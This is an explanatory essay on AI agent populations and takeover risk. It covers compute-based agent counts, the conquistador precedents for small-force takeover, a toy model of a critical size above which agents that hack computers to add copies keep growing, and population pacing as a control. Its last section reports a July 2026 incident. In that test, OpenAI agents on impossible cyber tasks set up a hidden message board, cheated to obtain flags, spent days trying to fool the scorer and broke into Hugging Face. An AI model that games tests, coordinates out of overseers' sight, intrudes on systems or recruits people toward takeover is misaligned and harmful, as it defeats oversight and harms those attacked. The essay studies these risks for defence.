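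Both columns also rely on H100-equivalents, which measure how fast a chip does arithmetic. But when a model is writing with a long text in its working memory, the limit is usually how fast the chip can move data in and out of its memory. Epoch AI's estimate doesn't model this directly, so a chip with 2.53 times the arithmetic speed of an H100 may not run 2.53 times as many agents. Epoch AI says a more sophisticated estimate could do so, as AI 2027 attempted for its research agents.

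### The agents that companies have counted

In 2026 two developers published figures. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that its agents solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI divided the agents into groups that could communicate internally, and the group that found the solution had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once. The work took about 88 hours, during which the agents working on the problem sent one another 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens.

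If 10,000 agents had produced all those tokens and worked the whole time, each would have written about 41 a second, almost exactly the speed devrandom assumed. This is only a rough check, because other groups were working on the problem too. At Epoch AI's central rate of about 2.7 million tokens per working day, 130 billion tokens would take 48,000 days, or about 200 years for one person with weekends and holidays off. The thinking-speed conversion gives more than 2,000 years, and the slow end of the METR range gives about 70. These figures give a sense of the scale, but they aren't serious estimates of how long a mathematician would have needed, since mathematical research isn't much like debugging.

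By OpenAI's standards, though, it was a small job. The agents used about 35 billion tokens a day, less than a five-hundredth of what GPT-5 was producing for customers a year earlier, although the newer model may well need more computation for each token. The number of agents also explains only part of the result, because they built on a smaller group's work and people decided which problem to put them on. Nearly 100 agents had already solved a related problem, in which the fluid has no viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems, gave them that solution to build on, and passed useful ideas from one group to another.

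According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 30,000 agents were doing ordinary research and engineering work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company's monitoring system analysed more than a billion decisions by agents that month. Divided among 30,000 agents, that is about one decision per agent every 80 seconds, a plausible pace for agents that write code and then wait for it to run.

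At 0.07 chips each, these agents would need about 2,100 H100-equivalents, less than 0.2% of the 1.19 million that Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Even at ten times as many chips each, they would need less than 2%. So the largest population that a developer has reported is far smaller than its computers could support, mainly because most of the chips serve customers or train and test new models. That count also excludes agents run by customers, which may be much more numerous.

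Such counts are hard to compare because companies can choose what to count as one agent. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) treats a controlling agent and its subagents as one unit if they act as a single system. By that rule, OpenAI's count of 10,000 might fall to a few hundred or stay the same, depending on how the group worked. A company could count every subagent to look powerful, or only the controllers to look careful.

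### What the count leaves out

Epoch AI points out that people could do many tasks that the AI systems of 2025 could not, however much computing power they used. Seven million human-equivalent AI workers couldn't replace 7 million employees, because most jobs mix tasks these systems could do with tasks that still required a person.

The agents at Anthropic give some idea of how much of a human worker's job AI still could not do in August 2026. Mint reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning that it could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. It did not operate fully on its own in any of the work measured, which would have meant finding a problem and then developing, testing and deploying a solution with nobody involved. The share Claude led had been less than 1% in February, so AI may soon be able to do the rest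 of the job. But in August the 30,000 agents still depended on people to decide what was worth doing, and supervising agents takes some of the labour they are supposed to replace.

The count also treats a year's work by one expert as equal to a day's work by each of several hundred novices. By this count, a model that can finish only short tasks, such as an hour of debugging, could produce any amount of human-equivalent labour, because a company can run more copies on more short tasks. The model might still be unable to finish a single project that takes a month. Whether it can finish long projects matters more to the takeover arguments than the total amount of labour, because the copies Karnofsky imagines would have to pursue a plan for months or years without losing track of it.

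If the work suits the AI, a number of AI workers that is small compared with the world's workforce can still be very large for a single field. Seven million workers would be about one for every 700 people of working age. But Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers employ only around 10,000 people in total, and not all of them are researchers. If even 1% of the 7 million, or 70,000, could do useful AI research, they would outnumber the human researchers at those developers by at least seven to one.

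## Small forces that conquered large empires

If a few hundred AI workers would be enough to take over, it matters less how many the world's chips could run. The precedent people most often cite for this is the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, sets out the argument at length. He points to three men in the early sixteenth century who started with very little and had no godlike technology. He was answering a common belief, which he describes in his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that a new AI would need such technology to overpower the rest of the world combined, because it would start out in a laboratory with hardly any money or weapons.

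### Three conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519. He fought some local peoples, allied with others, and reached Tenochtitlán, the Aztecs' island capital of more than 200,000 people. He took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him for some months. In the summer of 1520 the city's people rose against the Spaniards, who fled by night with heavy losses. The Spaniards recovered in Tlaxcala, a city-state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades, and returned the next year with a far larger army. Tenochtitlán surrendered in August 1521.

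Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532, when it was suffering from an epidemic and had just come out of a civil war. He arranged a peaceful meeting with the emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca, ambushed him, and killed at least 2,000 of his followers, many of them unarmed, without losing a Spanish soldier. Pizarro held Atahualpa hostage, later killed him, and then governed through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, led a huge rebellion in 1536.

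Afonso de Albuquerque helped plan Portugal's seizure of strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, and by 1513 he had taken many of them. In several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did.

Most of the figures below come from Kokotajlo and from Lakeman (2025), in *Conquest of the Incas*.

| | Cortés | Pizarro | Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europeans at the start | about 500 | 168 | usually about 1,000 |
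| Europeans later | about 1,000 | over 1,000, but rarely more than 500 in one place | about 1,000, with more support from home |
| Population of the empire | about 6 million | perhaps 10 million | several large states |
| Epidemic | yes | yes | no |
| What he won | the capital, in about two years | an empire, after decades of rebellion | a chain of ports |

Pizarro started with one soldier for every 60,000 inhabitants of the Inca Empire. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force with moderately better technology and cunning can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even if it has a tiny share of the region's resources, knows little about the place, and is divided by internal quarrels. He grants that three historical cases prove nothing about AI, but thinks they make takeover by a small AI less far-fetched than people assume.

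### What carried the outcome

Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors needed their technology, but that it didn't give them an overwhelming advantage. Spanish guns took two minutes to reload, so the soldiers fought mostly with swords, and many of them swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He may be underrating steel and horses, since even a surprise attack doesn't fully explain a result as lopsided as Cajamarca. But he is right to ask whether 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, and he doubts that they would have.

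Kokotajlo guesses that experience was the missing factor, giving the conquerors better strategy and diplomacy. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had been taking ports around Africa for a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. The Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with anyone like them. No AI has practised taking over the world, though, so Kokotajlo has to suppose that greater intelligence would make up for the lack of experience.

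Capturing an emperor let a few hundred men give orders to millions, but only while his subjects kept obeying him. Holding Atahualpa captive protected Pizarro for months. Holding Moctezuma protected Cortés until the people of Tenochtitlán stopped obeying him, and then the Spaniards were trapped in a hostile city.

Disease is the most serious rival explanation. Smallpox killed people on all sides in Mexico and wrecked the Aztec chain of command. When critics raised this, Kokotajlo added a caveat that his lesson might hold only in times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew it after reading three history books. He has some support, because a plague that killed nine in ten people in the Inca empire would still have left Pizarro facing a million. But epidemics also kill leaders. The Inca civil war followed the deaths of an emperor and his heir, apparently from smallpox, and without that war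 Pizarro would have met a united empire.

Kokotajlo replies that Albuquerque succeeded without help from plague or civil war. This is true, but Albuquerque, his only case without an epidemic, is also the only one who did not conquer an empire. He took ports and left the empires behind them standing. The political scientist Jason Sharman argues that this was the usual pattern. StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, a review of his book, reports that western European powers built large land empires only in the Americas, where disease mattered more than military superiority. In Africa and Asia they held mostly small coastal footholds.

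Sharman's work also weakens Kokotajlo's defence against the charge that he picked convenient examples. Kokotajlo says that few conquistadors failed, apart from perhaps a dozen expeditions that wandered about the Americas and starved. But Europeans avoided many of the fights they would have lost. According to another review of *Empires of the Weak*, in the New York Journal of Books, they deferred to Asian empires that could field far larger armies. Japan quickly adopted Portuguese firearms, and according to HistoryNet, only the greatest European commanders, each with his full army, would have had a chance there. Small forces' victories over empires in crisis are therefore poor evidence of what such forces could do to a strong and well-informed opponent.

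### The allies belong in the count

Cortés took Tenochtitlán with far more than 500 men. The historian Matthew Restall points out in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press) that fewer than 1% of the attackers in the final siege were Spaniards. Most were Nahuas, like the Aztecs themselves, and many were subjects of the empire. Kokotajlo gives similar figures, with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors attacking a city with 80,000 to 300,000 defenders, so the two sides may have been roughly equal in number.

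The archaeologist Carballo (2021), in *Native conquistadors*, thinks the conquest would have been impossible without native help. Tlaxcala supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, as well as food, local knowledge and a refuge after the defeat of 1520. The two battles for the capital support his view. In 1520 Cortés had perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 Spaniards and 12,000 Tlaxcalans, and the Aztecs drove them out. In 1521 he won with about as many Spaniards, or fewer, but many times more allies. Between the battles, smallpox had also struck and Cortés had built ships for the lake around the city, so the allies don't fully explain his victory.

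Similar evidence comes from Peru, where archaeologists excavated a cemetery at Puruchuco, near Lima, for people who had died around the time of Manco Inca's rebellion. According to NOVA's *The Producer's Story*, only three of 70 individuals clearly died from Spanish weapons. Pringle (2010), in *Francisco Pizarro’s Forgotten Army?*, quotes the excavators' finding that native maces or clubs probably caused most of the skull injuries. She adds that Spaniards might have picked up native weapons, and one cemetery can't settle who did most of the fighting in the war. But the evidence fits the view of the experts in PBS's *The Great Inca Rebellion* that the Spaniards needed years, and thousands of native fighters, to defeat the Incas.

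The Spaniards and their native allies both had reasons to exaggerate their own roles. Spanish veterans petitioning the crown for rewards deliberately understated the native forces, according to *Behind-the-Scenes of the Spanish Conquest*, while the Tlaxcalans claimed to have saved Cortés's life. Allies also mattered more in some places than in others. *Support by Foreign Indians in the Spanish Conquest of Yucatán* finds that native troops from other regions played a fairly limited part in that conquest, though this finding doesn't show how many local people helped.

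In his talk, Kokotajlo explains Cortés's allies by describing military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". People back the claimant they expect others to back, so each victory brings new allies for the next battle. Cortés's force grew from 500 to somewhere between 80,000 and 200,000 in about two years, which is seven to nine doublings. But in June 1521, tens of thousands of allies went home after the defenders captured 68 Spaniards and executed them on top of the main temple. They came back in July, when the defenders were losing.

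Superior numbers were neither necessary nor sufficient for conquest. Pizarro captured an emperor with 168 men. Four years later Manco Inca raised a vast army and failed to retake Cuzco, the Inca capital, which was held by 196 Spaniards and some 500 native allies, according to HistoryNet. The three cases are good evidence that a small group can begin a conquest, but poor evidence that it can complete one without gaining numbers, since in none of them did the small group succeed alone. At Tenochtitlán it seems to have needed a coalition about as large as the enemy's army.

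It isn't obvious whether the Spaniards were using their native allies or the allies were using them. According to Kirkus Reviews, Restall treats the native leaders who had been waiting to rise against Moctezuma as the real conquerors of Tenochtitlán in one of his books. When the city fell, the thousand Spaniards were far from controlling Mexico, and the native city-states Tlaxcala and Tetzcoco looked ready to dominate the region. Wars of conquest went on for another 26 years. The allies had expected something like the old system, in which a dominant city took tribute and left other rulers in place, but Spain wanted direct control. Carballo thinks this difference explains why the allies misjudged what they were helping to bring about.

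### Conquerors who fought one another

The conquerors did all this while fighting among themselves. Cortés's expedition was illegal, and in 1520 the governor of Cuba sent about 900 men to arrest him. Cortés defeated them with 266 Spaniards and 200 native warriors, then took the survivors into his own army. Pizarro fought a civil war with his former partner, Diego de Almagro, and both men died in the feud. Albuquerque took the port of Malacca against the orders of a Portuguese rival.

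Kokotajlo infers that AI systems could conquer the world while competing fiercely with one another. The examples do show that rivalry among conquerors is not enough to protect their victims. Rivalry can even push a conqueror to act faster, as it did with Cortés, who faced arrest if he went home without a triumph. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* applies this to AI systems that expect to fall behind newer ones, though it lists that expectation among its assumptions that might not hold.

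The Spanish conquests don't show that AI systems from different developers would ally against people, which needs a separate argument. The Spaniards shared a language, a religion and a king, and a defeated Spaniard in Mexico had few better options than joining the winner. Kokotajlo concedes that they were presumably "united in the ways that mattered", but AI systems might not be.

The quarrels also endangered the conquerors. While Cortés was away fighting the governor's men, the people of Tenochtitlán began to rise against the garrison he had left behind, and the revolt nearly destroyed him. People facing divided AI systems might get a similar opportunity.

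### AI systems that recruit people

The comparison is most useful for showing how AIs could recruit human allies. Kokotajlo suggests picturing humans against other humans who have AI advisers, rather than humans against robots. In this scenario the side with AI advisers wins, but by the end the advisers really rule, using the people who obey them to put down those who don't. People could help bring this about without meaning to fight humanity, if they wanted to beat a rival company or country, much as Tlaxcala wanted to beat the Aztecs, and misjudged what their advisers would do afterwards.

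If AI systems recruit people this way, counting copies understates their strength. A thousand copies directing 100,000 people are a force of 101,000, and the people bring bank accounts, weapons and the ability to physically enter a building. But recruits also make the operation harder to keep secret, because someone who discovers that an AI is running it can go to the police. Tlaxcala, by contrast, could march openly against its enemy.

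Smallpox also helped the Spaniards, and it spread without anybody planning it. AI systems could not count on a similar epidemic. They would have to create one, and it might kill people they still needed.

AI systems also depend far more on their opponents than Cortés did. He relied on local food, but he could get it from the Aztecs' enemies, and Moctezuma had no way to disable every Spaniard at once. AI copies would need something like Karnofsky's "AI headquarters" to escape this dependence. Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008) describe the artillery fortress as the one asset that served Europeans everywhere, because it let them defend what they had already taken. A headquarters might do the same for AI systems, but they would have to get one while they still depended on their opponents.

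Finally, people can read much of what AI systems write. Manco Inca assembled his army without the Spaniards or their native spies noticing. Copies that plotted through messages on a company's servers would leave a record, but this would help only if the company kept it and someone read it in time.

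## A model in which a population of AI agents grows only above a critical size

Crawley and Tanaka describe AI agents that break into computers to run more agents, which then help break into more computers. Cortés's army grew in a similar way, because each victory brought him allies who made the next one easier. Crawley and Tanaka argue that a group too small to sustain itself could start to grow if it were larger, even if no agent in it became more capable. They call this a toy theory and don't claim that it predicts real numbers. It came out in October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to test it.

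A population of AI agents grows if it gains agents faster than it loses them. Existing members might add agents by stealing a password that lets them run agents at somebody else's expense, installing a freely available model on a hacked computer, or recruiting agents that are already running. The population loses agents when their computing budget runs out or when somebody finds them and shuts them down.

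### Agents that work alone

The theory divides time into rounds, each as long as an average attempt to add agents, and uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | number of agents in the population |
| τ (tau) | length of one round |
| q | chance that one agent succeeds when it tries alone |
| p(N) | chance that N agents succeed when they try together |
| κ (kappa) | average number of agents that each successful member adds |
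| μ (mu) | fraction of the population that disappears in each round |
| β (beta) | how quickly the chance of failure falls as the group grows |

If every agent tries alone, the population gains κqN agents in an average round and loses μN. So:

change in N per round = N(κq − μ)

The population grows if q is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if q is smaller. Suppose each success adds one agent and the population loses a fifth of its members every round. The population then grows only if each agent has more than a 20% chance of success. If the chance is only 10%, a population of 16 shrinks by an average of 1.6 agents a round, and a population of 16 million shrinks by 1.6 million. Gains and losses are both proportional to the size of the population, so whether it grows depends on the agents' ability and not on how many there are.

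### Agents that work together

Now suppose that all N agents share one attempt in each round. One might look for a security hole while another writes the code to exploit it. If the attempt succeeds, every member can use the new access to add κ agents, so the population gains κN. The equation becomes:

change in N per round = N[κp(N) − μ]

The population grows when p(N) exceeds μ/κ, which Crawley and Tanaka call p_crit. Since p(N) can rise with N, the same kind of agent might sustain a large group but not a small one.

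To work out how fast p(N) rises, they treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible moves. Looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of paths to check, so the work grows very quickly with depth. They assume that each extra move of depth removes the same share of the remaining failures, and that N agents do N times as much useful work as one. If the tree splits in two at each move, doubling the number of agents pays for looking one move further. Each doubling of the group therefore cuts its chance of failure by the same percentage:

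1 − p(N) = (1 − p_ref) × (N / N_ref)^(−β)

Here N_ref is the size of a group that somebody has tested, and p_ref is its success rate. Doubling the group multiplies its chance of failure by 2^(−β). To find the critical size, put p_crit in place of p(N) and rearrange:

N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref) / (1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

This works only if κ is greater than μ. Otherwise the losses would at least match the gains even if every attempt succeeded.

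### A worked example

Crawley and Tanaka imagine a laboratory that tests 16 agents and finds that they succeed in 10% of attempts. The population needs 20% to replace its losses, and β is 0.035:

N_crit = 16 × (0.9 / 0.8)^(1/0.035) = 16 × 1.125^28.6 ≈ 463

Each doubling of the population cuts the chance of failure by only 2.4%, so 32 agents would succeed about 12% of the time. Reducing the chance of failure from 90% to 80% takes nearly five doublings. The laboratory would see its 16 agents decline in number and might reasonably conclude that the model was safe, although a population of 500 of the same agents would be expected to grow.

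The answer is extremely sensitive to β:

| β | Critical population |
|---|---|
| 0.0175 (half) | about 13,400 |
| 0.035 | about 463 |
| 0.07 (double) | about 86 |

Nobody knows β for this task to within a factor of two, so a developer can't use the formula to determine whether a thousand agents would be too many.

The critical size is almost as sensitive to the success rate that the population needs. If that rate were 25% instead of 20%, the critical size would be about 2,900, and at 50% it would be more than 300 million. Defenders could raise the required success rate by shutting down rogue agents faster. With κ at 1, if they caught half of the rogue agents each round instead of a fifth, the critical size would be larger than any population that now exists. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figure, but the result is a good argument for spending money on detection.

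Growth just above the threshold would also be slow. With κ at 1 and μ at 0.2, a population of 1,000 would grow by about 2% in the next round and take about 23 rounds to reach 2,000. That is roughly a day if a round lasts an hour, or five months if it lasts a week. Crawley and Tanaka don't estimate τ, the length of a round, although it would largely determine whether anyone had time to respond.

The equation describes the average population, which can differ greatly from a typical one. Suppose again that κ is 1 and μ is 0.2. A successful round multiplies the population by 1.8, and a failed round multiplies it by 0.8. At the equation's critical success rate of 20%, a typical population has one success and four failures in five rounds, which leaves it at 1.8 × 0.8^4, or 74% of its original size. A few very lucky populations keep the average steady while most shrink. For a typical population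 to hold its size, the success rate would have to be about 27.5%, which by the same formula requires nearly 7,800 agents. The gap is smaller if each round changes the population less.

### The Allee effect

Ecologists call this kind of threshold a strong Allee effect, after the zoologist Warder Allee. In 1932 he and a colleague reported that goldfish in water containing silver survived longer in a group than alone. In basic population models, crowding limits growth, but Allee's work suggested that having too few companions could limit it too. *Effects of intraspecific cooperative interactions in large ecosystems* (2021) distinguishes strong Allee effects from weak ones. With a strong effect, a species dies out if it starts below a certain number. With a weak one, a larger population grows faster at first, but even a very small one can grow.

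Allee thought the animals were unaware of these benefits, so he preferred the word "proto-cooperation". The agents in Crawley and Tanaka's model share their work, but the threshold would exist even if they didn't care about one another.

Biologists have studied thresholds of this kind as a possible way to contain gene-edited species, since a few escaped animals would die out. A few escaped AI agents might likewise not be a lasting problem. A large company deployment is more worrying, because its agents could start above the threshold if they turned to this task together.

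Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) applied ecology to AI risk before Crawley and Tanaka did. In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, they derived three risk indicators from ecological models.

### What happens when the assumptions change

Crawley and Tanaka state their assumptions and examine several alternatives in appendices. The first four rows below use their figures. Each of the other rows starts from the same worked example, with κ at 1 and the loss rate at 20% for 16 agents, and changes one assumption.

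| Assumption | Populations that grow |
|---|---|
| Useful work is proportional to N | above 463 |
| Useful work grows more slowly, as N^0.72 | above 1,714 |
| Useful work levels off, on a scale of 1,500 agents | above 550 |
| Useful work falls beyond 1,500 agents | between 761 and 2,610 |
| Each doubling adds 1 percentage point to the loss rate | above about 30,000 |
| Each doubling adds 2 percentage points to the loss rate | none |
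| There is room for 100,000 agents in total | between about 480 and 36,000 |
| There is room for 10,000 agents in total | none |
| Each success adds 1,000 agents, whatever the group's size | below about 1,120 |

I think the last row is the most serious difficulty. Crawley and Tanaka assume that a larger group gains more from each success, because every member can use the new access to add agents. That might be true of a security hole found in millions of computers. But a stolen password for a cluster with room for 1,000 agents lets a group add 1,000 agents, whether the group has 16 members or 16,000. In that case a small population grows easily, but a large one shrinks, because losses increase with size while gains hardly do. The population then has a ceiling instead of a critical size. Real break-ins are probably a mixture of the two, so whether a threshold exists depends on what the agents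 steal.

The assumption of a constant loss rate is also doubtful. A larger population sends more messages and uses more computers, so defenders have more chances to notice it. But it might also be better at hiding, or spread across so many companies that no single one could remove much of it. The table shows that even a modest increase in losses can outweigh the benefits of working together. In the example, each early doubling raises the success rate by about two percentage points, so if it also raises the loss rate by two points, gains never catch up with losses. Losses may also be sudden. If all the agents got in through the same security hole or use the same message board, defenders who find it might remove most of them in a day.

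Crawley and Tanaka also leave out the possibility of a shortage of computers, so their population keeps growing once it passes the threshold. In the rows for limited room, each success adds fewer agents as the population uses up the available computers. With room for 100,000 agents, the threshold hardly moves, but growth stops at about 36,000. With room for 10,000, the agents run short of computers before there are enough of them to succeed often.

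Agents might get in one another's way by repeating work or waiting for the same colleague to check it. If useful work levels off as the group grows, there is a critical size only when β is above about 0.026. If useful work declines in large groups, β must be above about 0.033, which is only slightly less than the 0.035 in the example. Crawley and Tanaka point out that agents could avoid the decline by leaving some members idle or splitting into separate groups. Agents able enough to be dangerous would probably do so, so I expect levelling off to be more common than decline.

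### How success grows with the number of agents

The formula depends on how often groups of different sizes succeed in establishing new agents. Crawley and Tanaka had to look for indirect evidence of this in results on other tasks.

*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested the largest groups. The agents received a working program and had six hours to write new code that behaved the same way, without seeing the original code or using the internet. They shared files, a chat system and a board for posting discoveries, and chose their own tasks without a manager. On the five hardest programs in a standard set of 200, a single agent's code passed an average of 19.3% of the hidden tests. The average was 20.7% with 8 agents, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128.

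Zhan and colleagues tried 1,024 agents on only one of the five, pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. The score rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024. Larger groups also worked faster. The group of 128 passed 30% of the tests within half an hour, while the single agent had not done so after two hours. In the largest group, several agents specialised in combining other agents' code, although nobody had told them to.

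If we treat these scores as success rates, they imply values of β close to the one in the example. The average over five programs gives about 0.026, and pandoc gives about 0.056. But β isn't constant even within one task. On pandoc it was about 0.061 up to 128 agents and 0.042 from 128 to 1,024, so the benefit of each doubling shrank faster than it would under the formula. Zhan and colleagues report no repeat runs, so some of this change may be due to chance.

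A bigger problem with using these scores is that they give partial credit. A program that passes 55% of its tests earns 55% of the marks, but agents may gain nothing from getting through 55% of a company's defences. The agents in this experiment also had shared tools ready for them and nobody trying to shut them down, whereas a rogue population would have to build its own tools while people looked for it.

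OpenAI's data are closer to hacking but cover at most 16 agents. In one of its tests, SEC-Bench Pro, an AI must show that it can exploit a weakness in complex software. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that going from one agent to four raised the score from 71.2% to 74.3% on this test, and from 90.4% to 92.2% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to the results for one, four and 16 agents, at five settings for how much reasoning the agents did. β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069 on SEC-Bench Pro and from 0.113 to 0.328 on BrowseComp. Each fit uses three data points, and they describe it only as a check that the theory is consistent with the results.

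Putting these values into the worked example gives critical sizes from about 1,800 down to 88 for the hacking test, and from 45 down to 23 for the search test. This spread shows that β depends heavily on the task. Exploiting a weakness is also only one step in adding an agent. The new agent must then be installed, keep running and be able to help with the next attempt. Researchers have reported that AI agents can hack into computers and replicate themselves, but the formula depends on how much more often they succeed in larger groups.

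OpenAI's data also give some reason to doubt the assumption that useful work is proportional to N. Crawley and Tanaka's fits imply that 16 agents together wrote only about 4.5 times as much text as one agent on the hacking test, and about 7.4 times as much on the search test. This suggests that a group's total effort grows more slowly than the number of agents, although text is a poor measure of useful work because agents can write a lot that turns out to be irrelevant. A β measured by comparing groups of different sizes would already include this effect.

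### Evidence that more agents can be worse

Tanaka has also found the opposite pattern. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes a test in which accuracy was highest with 16 agents and then fell, and 128 agents did no better than much smaller groups. He told destinationCRM, in *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?*, that large groups can split into competing camps. Such splits would matter less in hacking than in a debate, because a break-in either works or doesn't, and the camp that succeeds can show the others how. But the group could still waste a great deal of effort before then.

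Google and MIT researchers compared 180 arrangements of agents. According to Tom's Hardware Italia's *Cari aziende, più agenti IA non garantiscono risultati migliori*, adding agents tended to make results worse when a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. The agents in the worked example succeed far less often, so this finding doesn't rule out that teamwork helps them. The study also found that a single agent is almost always better when each step depends on the previous one being exactly right. Establishing a new agent is partly a chain of such steps, although the search for a way in is easier to divide among agents.

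The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents* reports that one agent usually did at least as well as a team given the same amount of computation, although teams did better when the text they worked from was badly corrupted. The study covered only reasoning about text. If the result holds more widely, Crawley and Tanaka's threshold is really a threshold in computing power, because each agent in their theory adds its own computing budget. Limiting the number of agents would then do little good if a developer could give each one a much larger budget.

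The technology writer Ramez Naam makes the broadest argument against expecting much from large groups. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he says that extra agents help solve problems faster but do much less to make harder problems solvable. He thinks the best evidence shows returns that are at most logarithmic, with each tenfold increase in agents bringing the same small gain or less. This is a good objection to the idea that a billion copies would quickly make themselves vastly more intelligent, but a critical population could still exist. Crawley and Tanaka's own formula is roughly logarithmic near the tested size, and a small gain is enough to start growth if the population was only just failing to replace its losses. A threshold would be ruled out only if returns leveled off before the agents succeeded often enough to replace those losses.

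### Raising the population in steps

Crawley and Tanaka propose "population pacing". A developer would run gradually larger groups of agents in a controlled environment and measure how often each group succeeds at hacking or at copying itself out. It would also estimate how many agents could run on computers they stole and how quickly defenders would shut them down. From these figures it would calculate the critical size and keep its deployments below it. Crawley and Tanaka want developers to make the results available for oversight, and they see population pacing as an addition to Dario Amodei's call to pace improvements in the models' abilities.

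The estimate would need repeating for every new model, because a number of agents that is safe for one model might be unsafe for its successor. In the worked example, more capable agents have a higher starting success rate, and agents that cooperate better have a higher β. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and encourages them to achieve goals together.

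A study of word choice provides independent evidence that testing one group size can miss what happens at another. In the study, described by NERDS (2026), a research group in Copenhagen, pairs of agents repeatedly chose words and were rewarded when they matched. Larger populations were more likely to settle on one particular word, sometimes one that the agents disfavoured individually. The size at which the outcome became practically certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. City St George's reports one reversal that appeared only in groups of six or more, and quotes the study's first author, Ariel Flint, as saying that nobody had thought to vary the number of agents. Choosing words is very different from hacking, but the study suggests that group size can change what agents favour, and not only what they can do. Crawley and Tanaka's formula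 covers only changes in what agents can do.

The direct cost of pacing looks manageable for a large developer. By a standard statistical rule, distinguishing a 20% success rate from a 10% one takes about 200 attempts at each population size. If 463 agents each used a million tokens per attempt, 200 attempts would use about 93 billion tokens, which would cost $2.8 million at OpenAI's price of $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol. Smaller differences take more attempts to detect. Distinguishing the 10% success rate of 16 agents from the 12% rate of 32 would take more than 3,000 at each size, so a cautious developer that doubled its population each time would spend a lot of time on testing. In a competitive industry, that delay would probably be a bigger obstacle than the expense.

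The tests are also somewhat dangerous, because measuring whether a large group can spread requires letting one try. The July attack on Hugging Face began in a cybersecurity test whose agents were supposed to be isolated. Developers could more safely test separate steps, such as finding a password or installing a model, without letting the agents do everything in sequence. But developers would then have to guess how the steps fit together, and the worked example shows how much a small error can change the answer.

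A developer would also have to decide which agents to count. Thirty thousand agents doing unrelated jobs aren't one cooperating population, so a limit on the total would be stricter than the theory requires. But the developer can't be sure in advance that those agents won't start cooperating, and it doesn't control agents that other companies run or models that anyone can download. OpenAI has already deployed about 10,000 agents together on a mathematical problem, but its published results on hacking-related tasks cover groups of only up to 16 agents. I think that gap is a good reason to test larger groups, even if the formula is wrong.

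## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by about 700 AI agents

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents at OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone on its own task in a cybersecurity test, but the agents found one another, and much of what they did next was possible only because there were so many of them. The incident shows what a large population of agents did without being asked to organise, but it can't confirm or refute Crawley and Tanaka's critical size because the agents didn't make copies of themselves.

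The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, researchers at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They analysed the messages the agents sent and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

### A test that many agents could not pass

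The test, called ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known weakness. The agent has to use that particular weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, and submit it as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be beaten this way, which they didn't intend. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, according to ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*.

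From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with enough computing budget to run for days. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent" and did not intend to release. Nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, but OpenAI had turned off its cybersecurity filters for the test.

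Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. On the evening of 8 July, one of them found that it could leave notes for other agents in a shared system that they all used to download software, and it asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this message board to send one another more than 70,000 messages and files.

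Closing one board would probably not have prevented this. OpenAI had wiped an earlier board on 6 July, when it replaced the shared system, and the new agents came up with the idea again within two days. Some of them started a less popular board five hours before the main one, so the new agents came up with the idea at least twice.

Within an hour of the first message, an agent suggested how to work out the correct flag for any task. Another agent, whose task was possible, solved it honestly and confirmed that the method worked. Cotra says in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that this took less than four hours. The agents could have submitted their flags and received perfect scores. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they got the flags. They spent the next five days trying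 to fool the scorer, although OpenAI's version did not make this check.

The belief was reasonable, but 1,200 agents failed to correct it. Nearly all of them were copies of one model and relied on the same published description, so adding agents gave the group more labour but few independent opinions.

### How the agents divided the work

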